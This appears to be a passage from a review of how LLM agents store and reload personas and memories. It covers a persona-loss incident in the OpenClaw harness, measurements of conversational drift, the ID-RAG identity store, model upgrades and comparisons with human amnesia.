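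*Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) compared six rules for choosing what to drop when an agent's memory is full. They included dropping the oldest items, the least recently used, the least important or a random selection, and condensing groups of memories into summaries. A hybrid of several rules had the best overall score, about 0.911, across 300 simulated runs. That score combines coherence, completed goals, memory for social information, privacy and cost, so a rule could score well overall and still be weak on one of them.

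A person who relies on an agent may care less about how well its memory works on average than about the worst thing it could forget. Suppose Jonas mentioned a nut allergy once, in March. A rule that deletes memories by age or use would drop the allergy long before his preferred font, even though forgetting the allergy could put him in hospital.

### Correcting a persona

Evidence can settle what Jonas eats, because his diet is a matter of fact. Mara's persona is a decision about how she should behave, so if the laboratory wants her to raise doubts privately first, no old conversation can prove the new rule wrong. The rule's validity depends on whether the person changing it has the authority to do so.

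The old records also need different treatment. A note that Jonas is vegetarian was always false, so the laboratory can remove it and everything built on it. A record of Mara objecting in a shared document in May stays true after the persona changes. Deleting it would falsify her history, but leaving it in the store gives her an example of the behaviour she is supposed to stop. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* describes Kumiho, a system that keeps every version of a memory, marks one as current and leaves outdated memories out of ordinary searches. With it, the laboratory could see which rule Mara was following in May without giving her both rules in September.

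A correction has to be checked in the agent's behavior as well as in the file, because a persona can be stored correctly but not loaded. Jonas can check a corrected fact by asking Mara to suggest a restaurant. To check a corrected persona, the laboratory has to give her weak evidence in several settings and see where she raises her doubts. The deletion tests above mostly concern codes, secrets and facts about users, so they show little about how long an old manner persists.

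### The five designs compared

The table describes each design in its usual form. The last column covers only what comes from memory, since a developer can add a persona to the system prompt in any design.

| Design | What persists | Who can write | How to correct one item | What survives the correction | What is loaded every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory stream | Observations, reflections and plans | The harness and the model | Delete or replace the record | Reflections and plans based on it | Usually a short self-description, plus the highest-scoring records |
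| Paged context | Editable blocks, all messages and archived notes | The model, background agents and developers | Replace the phrase in its block | Old messages, summaries and archived notes | The blocks, recent messages and a running summary |
| Vector store | Chunks of conversation or extracted facts | The harness, an extracting model and developers | Delete the entry and add the right one | Paraphrases, related chunks and sometimes a deletion history | Nothing fixed, only search results |
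| Knowledge graph | Dated facts, summaries and original messages | An extracting model and developers | Close the fact, or give it an empty period if it was never true | The closed fact, original messages and possibly old summaries | Nothing fixed, only search results |
| Plain files | Whatever the agent or a person writes, plus old versions if Git is on | The agent and anyone with access to the folder | Edit the line | Copies in other notes and old versions in Git | Chosen files such as SOUL.md and USER.md, up to a size limit |

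## Does a stored persona keep the agent in character?

Paul, the always-on agent that lost its persona in February 2026, is the best-documented case of a harness that stopped passing a stored persona to the model. Paul ran on a customised version of OpenClaw. Fraile Navarro reconstructed the failure from Paul's files, the conversation and the harness's code, all recovered from a backup.

### The missing 17,176 characters

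At intervals, OpenClaw sent Paul a heartbeat, an automated message telling it to check whether anything needed doing. If nothing did, Paul answered with a short code. When the persona was in the system prompt on every turn, the agent stayed in character in all 46 tests, including an exact replay of the original conversation. These results counted against Fraile Navarro's first suspicion that a long run of heartbeat exchanges had displaced the persona.

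The real fault was that OpenClaw left the persona out when it resumed a session. It ran Claude through Anthropic's Claude Code and passed the persona along as an addition to the system prompt, and Claude Code doesn't keep this addition between calls. Fraile Navarro placed a logging program in front of Anthropic's servers and compared two successive requests. The system prompt had 44,654 characters in the first and 27,478 in the second:

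44,654 − 27,478 = 17,176

The missing 38% of the prompt contained the persona, the heartbeat instructions and the information about the Discord channel. All 21 messages of the conversation remained, so the model could read a conversation in which it had been Paul, but its system prompt no longer mentioned Paul. Nobody could have noticed the missing text by reading the chat.

### What kept Paul in character

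Fraile Navarro then varied the persona text and the conversation separately. A session counted as a failure if the agent treated Paul as someone else, denied that it was talking on Discord, or sent the user the heartbeat code.

| Persona in the system prompt | What came before the user's message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | No failures in 20 sessions |
| On the first turn only | 1 to 15 heartbeats | Failures in 37 of 40 sessions |
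| On the first turn only | A human exchange rich in details of the persona | No visible loss of identity in 20 sessions |
| Restored for the user's message | Turns without the persona | Paul back in 10 of 10 sessions |

The number of heartbeats affected how the agent failed but not how often. All ten sessions with one heartbeat failed, as did all ten with fifteen. After one heartbeat, half the agents replied with only the code. After fifteen, none did, and they were more likely to explain that the message was meant for Paul.

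The sessions with a human exchange show that a conversation can sustain a persona for a while without the system prompt. If Mara's harness dropped her persona while she and Jonas were working on his draft, he might not notice. But an automated check of his inbox overnight could then be enough to make her greet him as Claude in the morning. The human exchange differed from a heartbeat both in who was speaking and in how much it said about the persona, so it isn't clear why their effects were so different.

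### A persona can be represented without being enacted

In the original incident, the agent went back to talking as Paul after the user objected that he was reading its messages on Discord. The same objection restored normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. One agent treated even the objection as part of a conversation between Paul and the user that didn't involve the agent.

The apparent recoveries were also misleading. Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul, whereas all 17 agents whose persona had stayed in the system prompt did. Those 17 typically said they were Paul, running on Opus 4.5. Most of the others said they were Claude, and four of them explained that "Paul" was the bot's name.

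These counts come from a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after coders disagreed about answers that named both identities. The original scheme gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the revision.

Fraile Navarro calls a persona represented when information about it is available to the model, and enacted when the model speaks as that persona in the first person. Perrier and Bennett point out that a stored component has to be in the context to have any effect, but a persona can be in the context without being enacted. Paul's name and history were in the context, and the model used them to talk about Paul as a third party.

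A change of identity could go unnoticed for a long time. When the user's greeting left out Paul's name, none of ten agents without the persona text showed any confusion, yet all ten said they were Claude when asked. The software that delivered the messages would also have hidden 9 of the 37 failed replies from the user, because it removed the heartbeat code from replies and sent nothing if no other text remained.

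The study has one author and covers one model and one harness. The heartbeats followed one another quickly, so the results don't show what happens over weeks. Asking an agent who it is produces only a self-description, and none of the experiments tested whether Paul's values or working habits survived.

An agent should still receive its persona on every model call. OpenClaw made this the default after someone else reported the same fault three months later, though the old behaviour is still available as a legacy mode. Even now, when OpenClaw runs on OpenAI's Codex harness, it adds SOUL.md only to the parent agent's requests, according to OpenClaw's *workspace bootstrap files*. A helper agent that Mara starts for a literature search might therefore work without her rule about weak evidence.

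### What hours of coding do to an agent's manner

An agent's manner can also change while its instructions stay the same. In ContextEcho, Ding and colleagues measured this drift from default character using 57 real sessions from 29 donors. Most of the sessions were software work, and together they contained 12,210 user messages. The researchers asked 25 unrelated questions in copies of the context, but the main results use five about coding, such as "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?"

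A model judged each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that disclaimed personal preferences, in the usual manner of an assistant, scored 3. One that committed to a favourite without hedging scored 0. The drift gap compares these scores with those after filler of the same length:

gap = mean score after filler − mean score after the real session

The session that Ding and colleagues replayed to 23 models had 1,242 user turns, in which the agent took 9,643 steps. Seventeen models had a gap of at least 0.30, but the results varied widely, as these five show:

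| Model | After filler | After the coding session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

A small gap means the session had little effect on the model's behavior, but the model may still not sound like an assistant. Opus 4.1 had a small gap because it already talked freely about its preferences after filler. Newer models aren't always steadier. In a later test on ten sessions, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

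The measured size of the effect depends on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of about 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 5. The averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, and their consensus was only 0.04. The judges agreed on which models drifted more, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

Some of the change can be measured without a judge. Ding and colleagues told four older Claude models to output a single command with no introduction or formatting. The models followed this instruction 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler.

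These are changes of manner, and they are little evidence of a change in values, because none of the 25 questions calls for a model to refuse a request, criticise a draft or deliver bad news. Questions about the model's name and nature produced a gap of only 0.09 even among models that drifted, and simple factual questions produced almost none. A model that names Python as its favourite language after a day of debugging may be just as honest about weak evidence as before.

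An agent with an assigned persona could even score lower for staying in character. If Mara's makers had given her a favourite programming language, naming it would be in character, but the judge would give her a 0.

### Compaction leaves the drift in place

The 57 sessions included 169 compactions. Scores just before and just after each compaction differed by an average of 0.03 points, with a 95% interval that included zero, so compaction did not noticeably reduce or worsen the drift.

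A likely reason is that very little technical context is enough to cause the drift. Sonnet 4.5 had drifted by the first step of the session, Haiku 4.5 by the fifth and Sonnet 4.6 by the twenty-fifth. A summary of a coding session is still text about coding, so it may well have the same effect as the conversation it replaces.

This kind of drift is separate from losing instructions when the context is summarized. A persona that the harness puts in the system prompt on every call survives compaction, but the agent's manner can still drift.

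### Reminders and placebos

Ding and colleagues could bring back the usual assistant manner with a reminder of about 78 tokens, inserted as a short exchange before the question. It told the model that it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and no opinions about the user, then gave an example of a one-line command. To find out whether the wording mattered, they also inserted placebo exchanges of the same shape that had nothing to do with identity. The scores below are for Claude Sonnet 5:

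| Inserted before the question | Mean score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo about writing short headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo about converting units | 2.00 |
| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The placebo about units achieved a third of the reminder's improvement:

(2.00 − 1.54) / (2.91 − 1.54) = 0.46 / 1.37 ≈ 0.34

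So part of the reminder's benefit comes from interrupting the work with any brief, orderly exchange. For strict output formats, the interruption accounts for nearly all of the benefit. Models followed the required format 82.1% of the time with no insertion, 89.4% with the placebo about units and 90.2% with the reminder.

The rest of the improvement is real but easy to overrate. The test asks the model for its favourite programming language after a reminder that it has no aesthetic preferences, which almost supplies the answer. That reminder would also be wrong for Mara, because it would push her from her persona towards the default assistant. She would need a reminder of her own rules, and a fair test would then show her a weak trial without mentioning evidence.

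The identity text worked slightly better as a reminder in a recent message than in the system prompt, by 0.15 to 0.43 points on four Claude models. The Paul study compared having the persona in the system prompt with leaving it out, so the two results are compatible. A developer can put the persona in both places.

In *AI YOU Town*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a system that reminds an agent of its assigned persona. Every ten turns, the system rewrites a short note of the agent's identity, speaking style, values, limits and recent commitments. They compared it with a fixed persona prompt over 100-turn conversations with eight fictional characters. A model rated fidelity to the persona 4.48 out of 5 with the refreshed note and 3.61 with the fixed prompt.

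The refreshed version also received only recent messages, while the fixed version received the whole conversation, so some of the gain may come from the shorter context. Results were less clear in Werewolf, a game of accusation and bluffing, where the measure was how far agents strayed from their assigned personality scores. Refreshing the note helped three of the four models, GPT-4o-mini the most, but made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly worse. Because the system rewrites the note from recent dialogue, a lapse in character could become part of the persona, as it could in Graphiti's summaries.

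How the harness labels speakers matters too. Most model interfaces label each message as coming from either the user or the assistant. When two agents talk, each should see its own messages as the assistant's and the other's as the user's, and one shared transcript can't be right for both. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, stored each message under its actual speaker and relabelled the history from each agent's point of view before every call. They asked agents about their concerns, emotions and motives before and during conversations, and measured drift from the embeddings of the answers:

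drift = 1 − cos(answer before the conversation, answer at turn t)

Drift was lower with relabelling on all three models tested, and in the conversations that people checked, agents stopped echoing their partners. If Jonas's laboratory puts several assistants in one channel, careful labels could stop Mara from mistaking another assistant's opinion for her own.

### What the agent falls back on

An agent may fall back on a default character, as Paul did, and that character differs between models. Lu and colleagues studied three models and found that Gemma 2's default was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, Qwen 3's to pensive and meticulous, and Llama 3.3's to patient and diplomatic. If Mara lost her persona, the kind of assistant Jonas was left with would depend on the model she ran on.

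Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, saw these differences grow over a conversation. They had two copies of the same model debate each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The models started from the same opening statement, but each gradually settled into its own recognisable way of answering. This also happened when a neutral role replaced the roles of supporter and opponent, so the pattern comes mainly from the model. When different models debated, some influenced their partners much more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, tends to comment on the conversation itself, and it got other models to do the same.

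Lu and colleagues report that coding and other well-defined tasks keep a model close to its default, while emotional conversations and questions about its own nature draw it away. This seems to conflict with ContextEcho, in which Ding and colleagues found drift after hours of coding. The two studies probably measure different things. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3's internal activations back towards the Assistant end of Lu and colleagues' scale, the judge didn't find its answers any more assistant-like. A model may still be playing the assistant while talking more freely about its tastes.

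### The same files with a new model

An agent's files can outlast several models. If Jonas's laboratory moves Mara to a newer model without changing her persona or memories, does she stay in character? A few studies have tested this kind of change directly.

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same persona and memories. The persona was an assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, and the memories described three occasions when it had resisted pressure to cut corners. In 5,760 runs, they asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it a workplace decision with a correct option, and then pushed back on its choice. In some runs, they gave the agent only the workplace rules, without the persona or memories.

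| Model | Complied with rules only | Complied with persona and memories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.2% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | about 93% | 94.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | about 94% | 93.8% |

When all three models had identical files, Gemma complied more often than DeepSeek or GLM. Both differences were statistically significant, though the one with DeepSeek only barely. DeepSeek and GLM didn't differ measurably. The files clearly helped only Gemma, which had the lowest compliance without them and the highest with them.

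GLM failed to comply in 6.2% of runs and Gemma in 2.9%, so moving an agent from Gemma to GLM would roughly double its failure rate. The gaps in compliance look small because all three models usually complied. Every model expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, so asking the agent beforehand would have revealed nothing. Kang and colleagues also tried adding a note that the agent's infrastructure had changed but its identity and values had not. The note made no significant difference.

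The effect of a persona is easier to see in an agent's style. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Four agents with the same model but different SOUL.md files averaged between 9 and 261 words per message. Five agents with the default files but different models averaged between 92 and 216.

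Wilson and colleagues conclude that the persona file has the stronger influence. But they designed the four personas to be as different as possible, and told one of them to speak rarely. They also used only one agent per condition and didn't run the same distinctive persona on several models. The experiment is good evidence that a persona file can greatly change an agent's style, but weak evidence that the style would survive a change of model.

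Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, moved the same personas between models. From the wording of an agent's posts, they could identify its model 92% of the time and its persona 33% of the time. The gap is partly due to there being only five models and many more personas. Guessing would identify the right model about 20% of the time and the right persona about 2.5% of the time. Both were identified far more often than chance, so a persona moved to a new model is likely to keep some of its own style and take on some of the model's.

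Some traits may not transfer to a new model at all. In *MatrAIx* (2026), a simulation with many personas, GPT-5.6 failed to play a long-winded character in all five attempts in each of four settings. Its habit of writing concisely was stronger than the instruction. Mara's makers asked her to be plain and brief, which would suit GPT-5.6, but an agent meant to ramble would lose its most obvious trait if it were moved to that model.

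The underlying model may affect the substance of an agent's advice more than it affects the agent's voice. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compared characters with different personas on the same model. Two of them, when asked about giving honest feedback on a friend's weak novel, sounded clearly different but gave much the same advice. This is a single example, but it suggests that if Mara moved to a new model, she might keep her blunt sentences but be more willing to let a small trial pass. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which analysed 345,667 agent runs, also found that working habits such as planning and deliberation depend partly on the model and change between model generations.

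The memories themselves can become less useful after the move. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small models answer questions from each other's notes. One model scored about 10 percentage points higher than it did with its own notes, and the other scored about 13 points lower. A likely reason is that Qwen wrote better notes than Llama. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes had kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's had kept 64.5%. Facts in a knowledge graph with a fixed format transferred almost perfectly. When the notes had lost information, rewriting them never brought the new model back to at least 90% of its normal performance. Going back to the original conversations did so in 34 of 48 cases when the move was in one direction. Goyal and Ray tested only facts, but an account of how Mara usually objects could lose detail in the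 same way.

None of these studies follows an agent that has built up months of its own memories and then switches to a new model. Kang and colleagues wrote their agent's three memories themselves. Mara's memories would include hundreds of examples of how her old model handled Jonas. A new model might imitate them, just as other companies' models in ContextEcho seemed to pick up some of the manner of the Claude transcript.

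The laboratory could compare the two models on the same weak trials before switching, but it would need a lot of them. If Mara's lapses were as rare as those in Kang and colleagues' study, twenty drafts would produce about one lapse with the worse model and about half a lapse, on average, with the better one:

20 × 0.062 ≈ 1.2 and 20 × 0.029 ≈ 0.6

By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference reliably would take around 600 independent tests of each model.

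## Should an agent's identity be stored apart from its experiences?

If Jonas's laboratory moves Mara to a new model, it can hand over everything she has saved as one store, or it can keep her persona in a store of its own. The argument for a separate store is about competition. In a memory stream, her rule about weak evidence has to outscore recent events every time, and it gains new rivals every day. Suppose ten of her n records describe her persona and the harness puts 25 records in the prompt. If every record had the same chance of selection, the prompt would contain on average

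25 × 10 / n

persona records. That is 2.5 when she has 100 records and about 0.13 when she has 2,000. Real retrieval isn't random, and a question about Mara herself would bring up many more of them, but Jonas mostly asks about his drafts.

*ID-RAG* (Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues, 2025) makes this case against a single general memory. It adds that an agent becomes too impressionable as other material dilutes its traits, and that people have no single place to check what it believes. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a harness for personal agents and similarly argues for keeping SOUL.md in its own directory, because behaviour shifts unpredictably as memory grows if the two are mixed. The harness inserts the persona, the memories and the current task under separate headings at every model call, so Mara could switch projects without changing her persona.

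OpenClaw's SOUL.md and Letta's persona block already store identity separately from experiences, and their harnesses load each one in full. ID-RAG also searches the identity store, so only the relevant part reaches the model.

### One decision with ID-RAG

ID-RAG, short for identity retrieval-augmented generation, keeps an agent's beliefs, traits, values, preferences and goals in a small knowledge graph, apart from its stream of events. Retrieval-augmented generation means adding retrieved text to a prompt before the model writes. For example, if Mara's graph includes the triple (Mara, has_rule, speak up when evidence is weak), that rule can be added to the prompt when Jonas asks whether forty patients are enough.

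1. The harness receives his question.
2. It retrieves related events from Mara's ordinary memory, such as last week's work on the proposal.
3. It combines the question and the events into a working memory.
4. A model reads the working memory and writes a query for the identity graph. In Platnick and colleagues' version, the query lists types of relation in order of priority, with some keywords. Here it might put "has_rule" and "values" first.
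5. The harness takes every fact with a high-priority relation, then adds medium-priority ones up to a set number. It tries the keywords only if it has found nothing. Mara's rule is among the results.
6. A template turns each triple into a sentence, and the harness adds the sentences to the working memory.
7. The model answers Jonas.
8. The harness may update the graph with anything new that Mara has learned about herself.

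In symbols, the model Π chooses its action A from the working memory WM together with the retrieved identity K:

A = Π(WM ⊕ K)

Jonas's question shares no words with Mara's rule, so a similarity search could miss the rule, but a search by type of relation would find it by requesting all her rules. Step 4 is the weak point, because the model has to realise that a rule might apply. In the experiment, the researchers gave the model written hints, such as to look up values and beliefs when the conversation turned to pollution. Mara's developers would have to write hints for whatever Jonas might ask her about.

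### The Riverbend election

Platnick and colleagues tested ID-RAG in a simulated mayoral election in an invented town, Riverbend. They used Concordia, a Google DeepMind framework in which a "Game Master" model decides what happens when agents act. Two of the five agents, Alice and Bob, were candidates with identity graphs of 17 and 16 nodes respectively. Alice was a planner who put preservation first, while Bob put modernisation ahead of the environment. The other agents were two voters and one that spread disinformation about Alice.

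Each run lasted seven steps, one for each simulated hour. The researchers made four runs in each of three conditions with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B:

- In the baseline condition, the model wrote a description of the candidate from general memory, as in Generative Agents.
- With full loading, the harness inserted the whole identity as text.
- With ID-RAG, it inserted only the facts that the search had selected.

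At every step, the candidates answered twenty questions about themselves, such as their profession and their view of old infrastructure. The score was the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of their answers and those of the correct answers, not the percentage of questions they got right. With GPT-4o mini, ID-RAG raised the score at the last step from 0.51 to 0.58 for Alice and from 0.52 to 0.60 for Bob.

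The test favoured the agents with graphs because they could search their graphs again during the quiz, and the correct answers came from those same graphs. One question was how many years of experience the candidate had, and Bob's graph contained the number. An example of the baseline text describes Bob as "analytical, technologically driven" and deeply committed to progress, which is fair but doesn't include his years of experience.

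For a second measure, of behaviour, GPT-4.1 read each candidate's full identity and rated how well every action fitted it, from 1 (a clear contradiction) to 10 (a perfect fit). On both GPT-4o models, Alice's actions scored higher with ID-RAG than in the baseline, and higher still with full loading. Bob generally scored lower, partly because the campaign was about the environment. Qwen2.5-7B scored around 9 in every condition, but its agents were mostly stuck in repetitive conversations, so an agent can evidently stay in character while doing very little.

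This scale would also penalize Mara's most likely failure only lightly. An action unrelated to the identity scores 5, so if she corrected Jonas's grammar and never mentioned the forty patients, the judge might well give her a neutral 5.

The experiment also doesn't cleanly test competition within one store. Instead of the original identity sentences, the baseline agents' memories held stories about their past that GPT-4.1 had written from those sentences. The gains may therefore come from giving the model a direct statement of who it is rather than a paraphrase. To isolate competition, the researchers would have had to put the same sentences in the general memory.

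Platnick and colleagues didn't implement step 8, so the graphs never changed. They also postponed a check that would block actions contradicting the identity. The models were old by 2026 standards, and four runs of seven steps are weak evidence of how an agent would behave over months of work.

### Loading all of it or part of it

Full loading needs no graph at all. The harness pastes in a paragraph, much as OpenClaw does with SOUL.md. Platnick and colleagues included it as an upper bound for small identities, and with GPT-4o it did better than selective retrieval. The average time to complete a run makes the comparison less simple:

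| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 127 minutes | 524 minutes |
| ID-RAG | about 103 minutes | 218 minutes |
| Full loading | about 75 minutes | 409 minutes |

Runs took longer when agents repeated themselves without making progress until the Game Master stopped them. Platnick and colleagues suggest that the whole identity overwhelmed the weaker model. That is hard to believe, because Bob's entire identity is fourteen sentences, about 170 words, and the prompts also drew on 25 retrieved memories. With only four runs per condition, a few very long conversations could account for much of the difference. Finishing sooner is also weak evidence that an agent stayed in character.

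No agent's identity in this experiment was long enough to need searching. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (Terranova, Ross and Birch, 2025) offers a hint of how long a text might have to be before it does. It compared full histories with retrieval for answering questions about conversations. With histories of about 23,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini did better with the full text on three of five types of question. Retrieval did much better on questions that had no answer in the text (84.3 against 52.9), and it used about 97% fewer tokens. With meeting transcripts of about 13,000 tokens, the full text gave the best results.

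These were questions about facts, and the two sets of texts differed in more than length. Still, 13,000 tokens is roughly fifty times the length of Bob's identity, and current models handle long prompts much better than GPT-4o mini did. Even a 2,000-word persona would fill only about 2% of a 128,000-token window. There is little reason to load only part of the description of an assistant like Mara, whose makers wrote a page or two about her.

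Some identities are too long to fit in a prompt. Platnick and colleagues designed ID-RAG for agents that represent real people, with graphs built from a person's digital records. Those records may include years of messages, most of which are irrelevant to any one decision. A sensible compromise is to load a short core of the identity every time and search the rest. ID-RAG already does something similar, since under its instructions every set of queries must include the candidate's profession and politics.

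An agent's core memory, which is always loaded, should hold what the agent wouldn't know to look up. If someone asks an agent where it was first deployed, the question prompts a search. But when a draft draws a confident conclusion from a small sample, nothing in it prompts the agent to look up a rule about weak evidence, so that rule should be in the core.

### Patients who could still describe themselves

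Developers of separate identity stores often appeal to human memory. Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, the recollection of particular events, from semantic memory, general knowledge that includes knowledge about oneself. For example, remembering an afternoon when you lost your temper is episodic, while knowing that you are short-tempered is semantic.

Some people with amnesia have lost their memories of events but kept their sense of who they are. *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self* (Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides, 2002) describes D.B., a 78-year-old man whose brain had gone without oxygen after a heart attack. The researchers read him 24 words, such as "lonely" and "river", and asked for a personal memory connected with each. Two healthy people of similar age produced a memory every time, but D.B. couldn't recall a single event from any point in his life.

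He then rated himself on sixty traits twice, a week apart. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.69, close to the 0.74 of the healthy pair. His ratings also correlated at 0.64 with his daughter's ratings of him, compared with 0.62 between the healthy participants and their children. His self-ratings correlated at only 0.30 with those children's ratings of their parents, so he wasn't just choosing flattering words.

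D.B.'s semantic memory was damaged too, so his case doesn't fit a neat split between events and general knowledge. He answered 42% of questions about facts of his own life, compared with 92% for the controls, and he thought that British explorers had discovered America in about 1812. His ratings of his daughter's traits were a poor match for her own ratings of herself. Klein and colleagues conclude that something specific to knowledge of one's own traits had survived.

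Other cases support the same conclusion. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996) found that W.J. described herself consistently during a temporary amnesia and after it had passed. After a motorcycle accident, K.C. could recall no event from his life, but he agreed with his mother on 73% of his traits. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, the accident had also changed him from thrill-seeking and extroverted to reserved. Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016) point out in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* that his ratings matched his mother's view of him after the accident, so he wasn't relying on an old description.

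One exception is S.G., the patient in Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023), *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory*, who had lost memories of his past and was less certain than others about his own traits. But the other cases show that a person can know what they are like without remembering the events that showed it. To that extent, they make a separate identity store plausible.

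### Where the comparison breaks down

The patients' tests measured what they knew about their traits, but people don't get their traits from that knowledge. D.B. would have behaved the same even if he had filled in the questionnaire at random. With an assigned persona, the description does produce the behaviour, so the agent that Fraile Navarro studied stopped acting as Paul without it. The closest thing an agent has to D.B.'s surviving traits is the default character in its model's weights, which doesn't need a separate store.

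D.B. may have inferred his traits rather than recalled a stored description of them. Juskenaite and colleagues propose that such patients imagine a situation, notice how they feel inclined to act, and infer the trait from that. A patient asked whether he is independent might picture a problem he couldn't solve and find that he would first try to fix it himself. If they are right, the evidence that the brain stores traits separately from experiences is weaker than it looks. A language model can't rely on this method because it predicts its own behaviour poorly.

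Patients whose self-image stopped changing offer developers a more useful lesson. *Who Are You?* followed seven people with severe difficulty forming new memories. Their self-ratings stayed stable for a year but didn't match their caregivers' ratings of them. The mismatch shrank when the caregivers described the patients as they were before their injuries. Similarly, K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, described her former personality. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* attributes the difference between her and K.C. to semantic memory, which was largely intact in him and badly impaired in her.

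An identity graph that nobody updates keeps an agent's identity stable but doesn't keep it accurate. A person with an outdated self-image still has their new personality, whereas an agent with an outdated persona keeps behaving as it did before.

A separate store can have its own rule for how fast it changes. AI YOU, the digital-twin system that Lin and colleagues built, keeps a profile of 22 dimensions and revises its numerical traits by weighing each new estimate against what it already holds. If a trait has mean μ and variance v, and a model estimates it at x with confidence c, then

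s = max(0.001, 1 − c)

new mean = (μ/v + x/s) / (1/v + 1/s)

Suppose Jonas has a digital twin whose agreeableness stands at 0.30 with a variance of 0.05. After an unusually polite afternoon, the model estimates 0.80 with a confidence of 0.6. Then s is 0.4, and the new mean is

(6 + 2) / (20 + 2.5) ≈ 0.36

One afternoon barely changes the profile, as a developer would want. But if the model outputs a confidence of 1, s falls to 0.001 and the mean jumps to 0.79, so a single overconfident estimate can outweigh everything the system had learned about him.

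### The case for remembered experience

The opposing view is that character can't be separated from experience, because experience is part of what makes up character. The philosopher John Locke held that a person is the same person as far back as their consciousness of past actions reaches. The neuroscientists Squire and Kandel, quoted in Klein's *Sameness and the self* (2014), call memory "the glue that binds our mental life". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* raises the possibility that agents may similarly acquire unique personalities as they become better at remembering what has happened to them.

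*The Situated Identity Test* (2026) makes this a requirement. Behaviour that fits a character sheet doesn't show that an agent is acting from its own history. A fresh copy of Mara with the same SOUL.md could object to Jonas's trial in the right tone and pass as consistent, but she would fail this test if she claimed to remember warning him in May.

Klein thinks identity can't depend so heavily on memory. He repeats an objection by Thomas Reid, who imagined a young officer who remembers being flogged as a boy and later becomes a general who remembers his first victory as an officer but has forgotten the flogging. If memory determines identity, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, yet the general isn't the same person as the boy. Any agent that retrieves only a few memories at a time is in the general's position. Scientific American reports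 a study in which partners and relatives of people with dementia saw the greatest disruption of identity when moral traits changed, while amnesia had no measurable effect on their judgments.

These arguments concern whether someone is the same person. Whether memories change how an agent behaves is an empirical question, which researchers can answer by changing the memories while keeping the persona fixed.

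### The same persona with different memories

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026), fifty agents chatted on three simulated social platforms with no assigned task. Each had a persona in a fixed system prompt and a separate memory that it wrote itself. The researchers added another agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then swapped memories or personas between saved copies and gave the copies a set of personality tests.

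An ordinary persona with authoritarian memories scored 0.66, and the authoritarian persona with ordinary memories scored 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the average ordinary agent's score and 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result. Across twenty pairs of agents, swapping either memories or personas moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards the donor, and memories had a slightly larger effect.

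That casts serious doubt on the idea that separation protects character, because these agents already had separate stores. The full, unchanged persona was in the prompt on every call, yet other memories still had a large effect. When Alisch and colleagues swapped two agents' memories and conversations and restarted the simulation, each agent behaved like the other from its next turn. A separate store guarantees that Mara's rule reaches the model, but it doesn't control what else is in the prompt.

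The 60% figure probably overstates the effect of experience alone. The authoritarian agent wrote its own memories, so they record its attitudes as well as events, and transplanting them also transplants some of its persona. All the exchanges used the same extreme donor, one simulated world and one model, Qwen3.5-122B.

In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of authorship by writing the agents' life events on their own. They gave models 100 personas, kept each persona in the system message throughout, and had the agent complete a personality questionnaire before and after an event such as a promotion, a divorce or a chronic illness. The agent also wrote a short reflection on the event. In a follow-up check of eight models, trait scores moved by an average of 0.10 to 0.24 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 when the questionnaire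 was repeated without an event.

A single event can slightly change how an agent describes itself even when its persona stays the same, but the change often doesn't suit the event. For example, people tend to become less conscientious after retiring, but the models usually predicted the opposite. Different personas also reacted much more alike than different people do, which suggests that most of the reaction came from the underlying model.

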